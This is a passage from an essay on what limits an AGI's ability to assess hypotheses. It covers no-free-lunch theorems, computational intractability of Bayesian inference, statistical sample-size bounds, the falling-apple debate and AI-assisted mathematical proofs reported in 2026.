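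By a standard theorem of probability, a Bayesian assessor would nevertheless be certain that its probability for "infinitely many" will approach 1 if that is true and 0 if it is false. There is no contradiction, because the assessor assigns zero probability to the set of sequences on which this fails. Whether that is reassuring depends on how well its prior matches the sequences the world can produce.

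Background knowledge can make such a question answerable. Suppose the ornithologist learns that, if black swans keep appearing forever, there is at least one among every thousand consecutive swans. Then a run of a thousand white swans proves that only finitely many are black. If only finitely many are black, such a run must eventually occur. She can therefore answer "infinitely many" until she sees one and "finitely many" afterwards, changing her answer at most once.

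Real flocks are finite, and many scientific questions are much easier than this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from particle physics, where conservation laws explain why certain reactions never happen. One method always proposes laws that permit every reaction seen so far and forbid as many others as possible. It is sure to settle on laws that fit all the observations, and it revises them no more times than there are known particles. On the evidence physicists have, its laws make exactly the same predictions as conservation of electric charge and the other conservation laws they had already identified.

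### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to support a much more sweeping claim, that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with somebody who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from previous days alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is right half the time on average, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened so far. David Wolpert, who proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important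 about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to scientists who follow fixed procedures, arguing that there is no basis in advance for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem depends on the assumption that all histories are equally probable. If they are, each new yes-or-no observation is like a fair coin toss whatever came before, so there is nothing to learn. Wolpert held that anyone who relies on a particular method has to show that the world isn't like this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has to justify the equal weighting and hasn't. Their argument seems stronger. A weaker result holds without the assumption. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone will fail in some situation where another rule would succeed. Putnam's argument is an example.

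Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weaker result leaves the standard methods of machine learning justified, because most of those methods need a model, a set of assumptions about the case at hand, as well as data. For example, Bayes' rule gives no answer without a prior. Nobody can prove that such a method will do well in every possible world, but mathematicians can often prove that it will do well if the model is right. A critic can always ask what justifies the model, and then ask the same of each answer, but scientists usually argue about particular assumptions that they can often test, such as whether the patients in a trial resemble those outside it.

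This defence is harder to apply to an AGI that chooses its own models. A statistician who gives a program a model adds judgement from outside. If a system picks its models using only what it has learned so far, the whole system is a rule that goes from data to conclusions, and the weaker result applies to it. Where it fails will depend on the assumptions it was designed with. The same is presumably true of people, whose starting assumptions come partly from evolution, although Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave open whether human reasoning follows formal rules at all. On the evidence reading, an AGI could therefore at best work out how far the evidence supports a hypothesis given certain assumptions. On the truth reading, its success depends on whether those assumptions suit the world.

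### Assessors that are part of the world

An assessor is also part of the world it makes claims about. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, studies devices that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions, whether by predicting, observing or remembering. To count as inferring the answer, a device must be right in every possible history of the universe that is consistent with its setup. Without assuming anything about the laws of physics or the device's computing power, Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no question it can't answer reliably. Suppose a machine will answer at noon by turning a lamp on for yes or leaving it off for no, and the question is whether the lamp will be off at noon. Either answer would be wrong, however much information the machine had beforehand. Wolpert concludes that in this limited sense, even if the universe is deterministic, Laplace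 was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future.

Two devices also can't each infer what the other will conclude if people can set up each one however they like, regardless of the other's setup. A related theorem doesn't need this condition. It uses a stricter notion called strong inference, in which one device can work out what another would conclude under any setup. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the theorem, which says that no two devices can strongly infer each other. One AGI might therefore be able to strongly infer another, but the second could not then strongly infer the first.

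These theorems count against the truth reading, but the first is less restrictive than it sounds. A bystander can easily answer the question about the lamp, and Wolpert notes that for any single question, some device could infer the answer. His limits also apply to people, since his examples of devices include a scientist reading an instrument. For example, a person asked whether their next word will be "no" cannot correctly answer yes or no.

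## What does limited computing power put out of reach?

An AGI can work out how far the evidence supports a hypothesis only if the calculation finishes within the time and memory available. Sometimes a lack of computing power is the only obstacle. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne stated that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, is prime. He was wrong, although he knew the rules of arithmetic, which are enough to settle the question. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding these factors, though anyone can check them with one long multiplication.

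### Finding a solution and checking one

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one method needs n^3 steps for a problem with n parts, and another needs 2^n. With 10 parts, both need about 1,000 steps. With 100 parts, the first needs a million and the second about 10^30. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would finish the first almost instantly and the second in about 40,000 years. Each extra part doubles the second method's work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more parts in the same time.

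A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A problem is tractable if such a method solves it. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

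Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists think that none does (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The intractability results below depend on that assumption. They don't imply that every NP-hard problem takes 2^n steps, because some have much faster methods that are still slower than polynomial time.

### Weighing evidence when everything is connected

The damp patch on the ceiling had two possible causes and one clue, so assessing it took one multiplication. A hospital patient may have several disorders at once, and each may affect the readings through bodily processes that nobody observes. Statisticians often represent such a case as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the ones that directly influence it and gives each a table of probabilities.

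Kwisthout's *Most Frugal Explanations* uses a medical network called ALARM, which has eight diagnostic variables, 16 observable ones and 13 in between. If each variable had only two values, there would be 256 combinations of diagnoses. The obvious way to find the probability of each combination is to add up 8,192 terms, one for each possible state of the variables in between. That makes about two million terms in total, which a laptop can add up easily. With 100 such diagnostic variables, there would be 2^100 combinations, and the same method would have to compute a separate sum for each.

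Cleverer methods avoid much of this work, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. According to Valtorta and Loveland (1992), in *On the Complexity of Belief Network Synthesis and Refinement*, this is so even for someone who already has all the correct local probabilities. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the answer is NP-hard too. Even a very crude guarantee is too much to ask for. Suppose a program could always estimate a probability to within 49 percentage points, and take a puzzle with 100 on-off switches, some rules about which settings are allowed, and at least one solution. Someone could solve it like this:

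1. Build a network in which each switch is on or off at random, and enter as evidence that the settings obey all the rules.
2. Ask the program for the probability that the first switch is on.
3. If the estimate is 50% or more, the true probability is at least 1%, so some solution has the switch on. Set it to on.
4. If the estimate is below 50%, the true probability is below 99%, so some solution has the switch off. Set it to off.
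5. Add that setting to the evidence and do the same for the next switch.

After 100 questions, the settings solve the puzzle. Solving such puzzles is NP-hard in general, so making estimates with that guarantee must be NP-hard too.

An assessor often wants the best overall explanation, not just one probability. Tom Bylander and colleagues proved in 1991 that finding the most plausible combination of causes that accounts for all the findings is NP-hard in general. Part of the difficulty comes from causes that exclude one another or cancel one another's effects. Kwisthout adds that it is also intractable to find an explanation almost as probable as the best one, or one that closely resembles it.

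Somebody also has to supply the probabilities in the network. Valtorta and Loveland describe MUNIN, a system for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases that had grown to about 1,000 variables by 1989. Its developers estimated that learning 270 of its probabilities from data would take at least 10,000 cases. They relied instead on medical textbooks and papers, and adjusted the numbers when the system disagreed with experts about test cases. Valtorta and Loveland proved that this kind of adjustment can be intractable even in very simple networks. The problem remains intractable when the experts' first estimates are good, and when the network has to match only a certain percentage of the cases.

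### A scientist with perfect data

Better evidence would not remove the difficulty. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagine a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who wants to explain how a system such as a human mind produces its behaviour. They ask how much work she would have left if her observations contained no errors, she had access to all the facts, present and future, and only one acceptable theory fitted them.

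Her data are a list of situations, each paired with something the system did in it. She has to write down a rule, short enough to publish, that permits every observed behaviour in the situation where it occurred, or report that no such rule exists. For example, she might assume that people assign a value to each option and choose any option above some personal threshold. She would then have to find values and thresholds that match every recorded choice.

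Rich and colleagues prove four theorems about rules that describe what a system does, and four matching ones about step-by-step accounts of how it does it:

- With no limit on the length of the explanation, there are scientific languages for which no program can do the task.
- With a limit on length, a program can always do it.
- Even with a limit on length, and even if the language can describe only systems whose behaviour is easy to compute, there are languages for which the task is intractable.
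- Under those same conditions, checking whether a proposed explanation fits the data is always tractable.

The length limit matters because it lets a program try every possible explanation and then stop. Without the limit, a program that has found no explanation can't rule out a longer one that works. But trying every explanation takes far too long. Rich and colleagues consider a method whose steps double with each observation. It needs about 10^30 steps for 100 observations and about 10^150 for 500. The universe contains fewer than 10^82 atoms and is less than 10^18 seconds old. If every atom had been a computer performing 10^18 steps a second since the universe began, they would have completed fewer than 10^118 steps.

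Finding an explanation is still intractable even if it only has to fit half the data, or if the system being explained has few internal states and follows simple rules. However, the theorems establish only that some languages of explanation make the task intractable, so they do not show that every science faces this difficulty.

Rich and colleagues conclude that scientists should not reduce their thinking to a fixed procedure, and that a research community should welcome an unlimited number of approaches. This fits poorly with their assumption that scientists can do only tractable computations. A thousand researchers following hunches are still a finite collection of brains. A variety of approaches may well make a lucky hit more likely, but an AGI could try a thousand approaches too.

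Dr Conjectura could recognise a good explanation if she stumbled on one, but she can quickly check only whether it fits the data. On the simplest version of the definition, a rule that permits any behaviour in any situation fits perfectly and explains nothing. A more specific rule might fit 365 observations and fail on the next one. She avoids these problems only because she is assumed to have all the facts, and just one acceptable theory is assumed to fit them. A real assessor has to ask whether some rival explains the data better, and looking for that rival means returning to the intractable task. Critical assessment therefore includes finding rival hypotheses as well as checking the one at hand, even when somebody else has supplied it.

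### Having information without seeing what follows

Standard probability theory does not allow for Mersenne's mistake. It requires a reasoner to give a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what the reasoner is certain of. No real reasoner could do this, and philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that considering how much computation a task requires gives us a new way to understand the problem. He rejects the view that once we know something is computable, how efficiently it can be computed is merely a practical question.

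The amount of computing any single calculation needs is a practical limit by the definitions used here, because enough time would overcome it. But no fixed amount of time is enough for problems of every size, and nobody can add more computing power than the universe can support.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an account of how a reasoner with limited computing power could hold sensible beliefs about mathematics. They called it logical induction, and it works like a betting market:

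1. Each day, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for each of a growing list of mathematical statements. The price is its probability for the statement.
2. Imaginary traders, each of them a polynomial-time program, buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true.
3. The program chooses its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

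Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Its prices gradually become consistent with one another, and it learns to assign high prices to whole families of theorems before anyone has had time to prove them one by one. For digits of pi too remote for any trader to calculate, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents if the traders can find no pattern in the digits. This seems like the right answer for somebody who can't do the calculation. Logical induction therefore gives a standard for reasoning under limited computing power, but the program is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern only what happens eventually.

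The same problem affects ordinary evidence. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts an encrypted message and wants to assess the hypothesis that it orders an attack on Tuesday. If the message is reasonably long, only one key will decrypt it into intelligible text. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every key, read the message, and become almost certain whether the hypothesis was true. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. An analyst who can't break the cipher sees only what look like random characters, so the text doesn't change the probability they assign to the hypothesis. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no weakness. Axios reports that Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI laboratories are withholding major results in cryptography.

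In their review of machine learning in physics, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) describe a recent attempt to measure this kind of hidden information. The measure, called epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with a given computing budget can extract from a dataset. Anything it can't extract looks like noise to it. The order in which the data arrive can affect what such a learner learns, whereas an ideal Bayesian would reach the same conclusion in any order.

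Calculation can also give an observer with limited computing power something new. Simulating known physical laws puts structure into a form the observer can use, even though it adds no information in the classical sense, because the laws and starting conditions already determine the range of results.

This makes the evidence reading ambiguous. It could mean how far the evidence supports a hypothesis for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which an AGI will often be unable to work out, as with an unbroken cipher. It could also mean how far the evidence supports the hypothesis given the calculations the AGI can do. Leaving the odds unchanged may then be correct, but two AGIs with different computers could disagree about the same evidence and both be right.

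### How often do the hard cases come up?

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the fullest argument that NP-hardness implies little about how powerful AI could become. The essay responds to the writer Ramez Naam and others, who argued that even a far more intelligent machine would achieve only a little more than people do, because important problems become so much harder as they grow.

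Gwern replies that real problems are often much easier than the worst case. David Deutsch's example of an intractable problem was the travelling salesman, but people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for a world tour of 1.9 million cities. Gwern also quotes a 2012 report on a planning program that solved a logic problem with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables in under 15 seconds, excluding setup time. Such problems have a structure that a good program can exploit.

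Medical evidence can have helpful structure too. Kwisthout considered a case in which two pressure readings in the ALARM network are high and every other reading is normal. The most probable explanation, at 58%, was low blood volume and no other disorder. Five of the 13 intermediate variables did not affect which explanation was best, so a program could have reduced its computation by giving them arbitrary values. Kwisthout shows that finding a good explanation can be tractable when conditions like this hold.

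Success with puzzles and routes doesn't fully carry over to weighing evidence, though. Anyone can quickly check a program's solution to a puzzle, but if the program gives a hypothesis a probability of 30%, no known way of checking that figure is both quick and reliable in every case. A shortcut that usually works could be badly wrong about one unusual patient without anybody noticing.

Limited computing power also restricts how well answers can be approximated. One example is the problem of dividing a group of people in two so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that an AI system at OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing even slightly better results than the standard method is NP-hard for a range of such problems. This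 too is a limit on what anyone can guarantee in every case, and particular groups may be easy to divide.

Gwern's most useful suggestion for assessing hypotheses is to change a hard problem into an easier one. A warehouse robot with poor vision can navigate well if someone paints lines on the floor, and much of experimental design makes inference easier in a similar way. An assessor who wants to know whether speed cameras reduce crashes could try to model traffic, weather, policing and everything else that affects both crashes and the choice of camera sites. If the council instead chose the sites at random, none of those factors would influence which sites got cameras, and comparing average crashes at sites with and without them would mostly answer the question.

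Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will soon run out of room for improvement. But the evidence reading holds that an AGI could *always* work out how far the evidence supports a hypothesis, so even a few hard cases matter to it. These limits don't affect the human-comparison reading, because they apply to brains too.

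### When the laws are already known

Some hypotheses in physics are very hard to assess even though well-tested laws determine whether they are true. One example is the hypothesis that a new compound's band gap is between two given values. The band gap is the range of energies that a material's electrons cannot have, and it helps to determine the colour of an LED. Given the arrangement of the atoms, an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926 determines the band gap to an excellent approximation.

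Physicists can't solve the equation exactly for most materials. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If a physicist divides the space around the atoms into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. A full description needs a number for every combination of positions, and there are 1,000^28, or 10^84, combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

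Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for one popular method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one as the fourth power. If the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the first would take about two years and the second about 19,000 years. Both run in polynomial time, so even problems classed as tractable can be out of reach in practice. The faster method can get a band gap wrong by a factor of two, and the more accurate one can still be off by several percent.

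An AGI would probably find better approximations. But mathematics determines how much accuracy a given amount of computing can achieve, and intelligence can't change that. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, argues that for many systems the only general way to find out what will happen is to work through every step. He adds that such systems always contain "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and he describes scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets. Nobody can tell in advance whether a particular question can be answered within one.

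The history of protein folding is a reason to be wary of pessimism. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately from examples of known structures, after Naam had offered protein folding as an example of a problem that would hold AI back. AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the general problem, and natural proteins may be unusually easy cases because they evolved to fold reliably. For many materials, researchers can also find the band gap much more simply by making a sample and measuring it.

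### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical conjectures show most clearly what more skill and computing can do, because nobody has to collect any data. If the axioms imply a conjecture, a proof exists, and the task is to find it. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and the program Lean can do it line by line if the proof is written in Lean's formal language.

In 2026 AI systems found many more proofs than most people had expected. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the release included solutions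 to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of the company's Claude model.

Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had ever shown that a proof was out of reach. The obstacle was the limited skill and patience of the people looking for one. The same could be true of many scientific questions that now look hopeless, so long human failure is poor evidence that a question is intractable.

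None of these proofs contradicts the hardness theorems. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method will do it quickly in every case. OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly 9% of them. The Hindustan Times notes that the company has released no data on which problems the system failed to solve. Some of the unsolved problems may need only a few more hours of computing, and others may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

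People can also find and check a proof without gaining much understanding from it. The month before, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. That may not matter for assessing the hypothesis itself, but it matters more for assessing the next one, since people often judge a new idea by how well it fits with what they already understand.

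Some of the new results make the limits on computation firmer. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted instead of added. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 table with well under a million multiplications, but the best known method for the permanent needs around 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, as before.

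In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no calculation built only from additions and multiplications can find the permanent of a matrix in a polynomial number of steps (Lance Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The number of steps that the proofs show to be necessary is more than polynomial but less than exponential, so a much faster method than the best known one could still exist (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The result has some bearing on assessing evidence, because computing a permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, and exact inference in a Bayesian network involves the same kind of sum. But ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, so the proofs don't settle how hard it is for them to compute permanents or do exact inference.

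It doesn't settle P versus NP either. Fortnow thinks that question remains far out of reach for both people and machines. A day later, in a blog post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. With such a proof, the results on inference and explanation would no longer depend on assuming that P ≠ NP. If P = NP instead, those tasks would be tractable in the technical sense, but as Axios notes, the proof might not supply a method fast enough to use. A method that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but it would need 10^100 steps for a problem with ten parts.

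## How much can be concluded from limited data?

An assessor has to find out, by tossing a coin, whether it is fair or has a 51% chance of landing heads. A test with a fixed number of tosses needs about 27,000 to keep the risk of error at 5% whichever coin it is. No intelligence, however great, could design such a test with fewer tosses.

### Telling two coins apart

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson identified the best possible test in 1933. It works out the likelihood ratio for all the tosses together and picks the biased coin if the ratio is above a chosen threshold. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that this procedure minimises the average probability of error. Any rival test that makes fewer mistakes with one coin must make more with the other.

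For these two coins, the test amounts to counting heads. In 27,000 tosses, the fair coin lands heads 13,500 times on average and the biased one 13,770 times, so the cut-off is halfway between, at 13,635. Chance typically moves the count by about 82, which is just small enough that each coin falls on the wrong side of the cut-off only 5% of the time. With 10,000 tosses, the risk of error would be about 16%.

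This many tosses are needed because each one provides so little evidence. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 in favour of the biased coin, and tails 0.98. If 510 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the proportion expected from the biased coin, the combined ratio is only about 1.2. An assessor who started out 50% confident that the coin was biased should now be 55% confident. An AGI could do no better with those 1,000 tosses, and on the evidence reading it wouldn't need to, because 55% is the right answer.

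The number of tosses needed depends heavily on how much the two hypotheses differ. Halving the bias, so that the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, roughly quadruples the number. But five tosses are enough to tell a fair coin from a two-headed one, since a fair coin lands heads five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

An assessor who can stop early needs fewer tosses on average. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that updates the likelihood ratio after every toss and stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculate in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that with a 5% risk of error this reduces the average sample by 51%, which for the coin means about 13,000 tosses. Their calculation is for an idealised continuous process, but a coin with such a small bias behaves almost identically. No test with the same error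 rates has a lower average than Wald's, so 13,000 is also a limit on the average number of tosses.

These limits apply only if the assessor has no evidence besides the tosses. A cleverer assessor might put the coin on a precise balance, or film a few tosses and model how the coin tumbles. In many sciences, most of the skill is in finding a measurement for which the rival hypotheses make more sharply different predictions.

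### Why some tests need assumptions

Children with bigger feet tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and more practice at reading. A researcher might ask whether foot size and reading ability are still related among children of exactly the same age. If they aren't, statisticians call the two *conditionally independent* given age. They test for conditional independence to find out whether a third factor accounts for a pattern.

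A good test has a low false-alarm rate, so it rarely reports a relationship that isn't there, and high power, so it is likely to detect one that is. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that without further assumptions no test can have both. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every possible continuous distribution of age, shoe size and reading ability, its chance of detecting a true relationship is also at most 5%. The researcher could match that by ignoring the data and reporting a relationship at random 5% of the time. This holds however strong the relationship is and however many children the researcher measures.

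The trouble comes from treating age as a continuous quantity. In some bizarre world, the digits of a child's exact age, from the twentieth decimal place onwards, could encode both shoe size and reading score. Anyone who knew a child's exact age could then read off both numbers, so shoe size would add no information about reading score, and the two would be conditionally independent given age. But the researcher's data would look the same as data from a world in which bigger feet really do go with better reading at every age. Measuring age to more decimal places wouldn't help, because the code could always start further along. So a test that avoids false alarms in every such world can't report a relationship in ours, even if one exists.

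If the researcher records age only in whole years, the problem disappears, because the researcher can compare children within each year group. But that answers a slightly different question, since a child who has just turned seven differs from one who is nearly eight.

In practice, researchers rule out the bizarre worlds by assumption. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A researcher can assume that the data follow a known type of formula, that the distribution of one variable is known for each value of the third, or that the other two variables change smoothly with the third. Smoothness is a very safe assumption for the children, because we know enough about growth to be confident that the size of a child's feet doesn't depend on the twentieth decimal place of the child's age. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, and for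 a less familiar subject, such as the activity of thousands of genes, it may be much harder to tell which assumptions are safe.

Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, asked whether unlimited data would remove the need for assumptions. She required only that a test's false alarm rate eventually fall to 5% in each possible world. Two earlier papers had claimed that a test could then eventually detect every relationship, but both proofs contained errors. Sutherland proved that for any test that meets this weaker requirement, there are relationships it has barely more than a 5% chance of detecting, however much data it gets.

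She also found a test that does much better than Shah and Peters' result might suggest. The researcher chooses a threshold strength, and with enough data the test is nearly certain to detect any stronger relationship. A relationship half as strong as the threshold has a 52.5% chance of detection. But nobody can say in advance how much data is enough, because however large the sample, there are worlds in which the false-alarm rate is still too high.

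### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks people badly underestimate how much a powerful mind could learn from a little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, stars flicker for six weeks, transmitting one bit of information per second, or about four million bits in total. A world full of Einsteins spends ten years analysing the pattern and works out that it is probably a picture of objects in a universe with different physics. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third picture the scientists have a good theory of how the objects move.

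Yudkowsky then claims that in our own universe, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be directly considering Einstein's.

Yudkowsky's argument rests on the fact that one bit of data can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. (A surprising bit can eliminate more, but an outcome that would rule out 90% of the probability has only a 10% chance of occurring.) Twenty bits could therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million equally probable ones. An uncompressed frame from a one-megapixel webcam contains 24 million bits, while the equations of general relativity would take perhaps a few thousand to write down. So a limit exists, but Yudkowsky argues that human scientists have come nowhere near it.

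He also acknowledges that a bit adds nothing if it repeats earlier data or is uncorrelated with the question. These exceptions matter a great deal. A coin toss is one bit of data, but if both coins are equally probable beforehand, the first toss provides only about 0.00007 bits of information about which coin was tossed.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, published a detailed reply in 2023. It grants that the first few frames would be very informative. From the way the pattern on a rotating apple shifts, a superintelligence could probably infer that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame could reveal that it is accelerating. But later frames would mostly repeat what the earlier ones had shown. A 400-megapixel photograph contains an enormous amount of data, but not if somebody left the lens cap on.

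Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, and a webcam can't detect this between apples. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, their mutual gravity would move each apple just over a nanometre towards the other, if nothing else acted on them. One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, nearly a million times as far. (The post's figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, but this doesn't affect its point.) A gentle breeze would push each apple several billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls it. A video of the two apples falling side by side would seem to count against the idea that masses attract, since both accelerate downwards and neither visibly moves towards the other.

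Other explanations would fit the frames at least as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To arrive at Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object out of view was about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

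Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal reads the story as saying that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration. That claim is almost trivial, because Solomonoff's predictor includes every computable theory before it receives any data.

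The video frames of a falling apple would hardly favour general relativity over Newton's theory, because the two theories' predictions for the fall agree to within about one part in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and any preference between the theories would have to come from the prior.

The other evidence in a photograph gives Yudkowsky's defenders a better argument than the fall itself does. A photograph shows how light reflects and bends, and the existence of apples, cameras and someone to point them implies a universe with chemistry and life. A mind with unlimited computing power could simulate every simple set of physical laws and see which ones produce such things. This might work, but it would take far more computing power than any physical machine could have. Relying on the photographs would also be risky. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that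 its two pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

Titotal makes the stronger argument about the example, but Yudkowsky's broader point, that people extract only a small fraction of the information in their data, is much harder to dismiss.

### Findings in old data

A real AGI would start with the published record, including Cavendish's measurements and centuries of astronomical observations, rather than three frames. titotal accepts that this would make it far less constrained than the machine in the thought experiment.

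No person can read more than a tiny part of that record, so some questions that seem to lack evidence may have evidence that nobody has read. In October 2026 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a question he had been unable to answer since 2022. The question was who drew an anonymous 1808 sketchbook at Yale University, which has 34 pages of drawings from a journey between Montreal and Fort William, a trading post on Lake Superior. Humphries gave the model scans of the sketchbook and the names of two possible artists.

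According to CzechCrunch's *Jako nejlepší detektiv na světě*, the model took 22 minutes. It ruled out both of Humphries' suggestions, because the two men were elsewhere on the dates of three of the drawings. It then found a fur merchant's diary recording that a French viscount, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, had set off west from near Montreal on 6 June 1808. This fitted a drawing of the Ottawa River dated five days later. An old collection of letters showed that Chabot had been at a fort further along the route, and a footnote in a 2014 dissertation mentioned that he had kept a travel diary.

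The model recommended checking its answer against that diary, which Cleveland State University had on microfilm. Humphries ordered a copy, and the handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch, then described a view that matched one of the drawings in detail.

Thousands of people travelled that route every year, and the merchant's diary contained no hint that Chabot could draw. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* quotes Humphries as saying that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did. The model formed the hypothesis entirely from sources that were already public, but the strongest evidence came from a document that somebody still had to order from an archive.

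An AGI that had read everything would also have read many errors. Journals have long preferred to publish positive results, so the published record contains too few reports of drugs that didn't work. A skilled assessor can estimate the size of this bias and correct for it, but can't recover the results of a particular trial if the investigators never wrote them down.

### Gathering what is missing

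When the existing data don't contain the answer, an AGI could try to collect new evidence. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that AI may never reach scientific truth by computation alone and will have to learn from experiments. These can be slow and expensive. Determining one protein's structure by crystallography, for instance, can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

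Experiments on people are often much larger because many treatments, like the biased coin, have small effects. Suppose that 2% of patients with some condition die each year, and a new drug might reduce this to 1.8%. With the same 5% risks of error, a one-year trial would need about 100,000 patients taking the drug and 100,000 not taking it. If deaths were the only evidence, no statistical method could get the same reliability from a fixed sample of a few hundred such patients.

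But an AGI could design a better trial. If it could identify patients with a 20% risk of dying, and the drug reduced their risk by the same proportion, to 18%, about 8,300 patients in each group would be enough. It could also stop the trial early if the results were clear. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a simulation in which a standard test needed 280 observations, while one that could stop early needed about 139 on average. When the effect was larger than expected, the average fell to 76.

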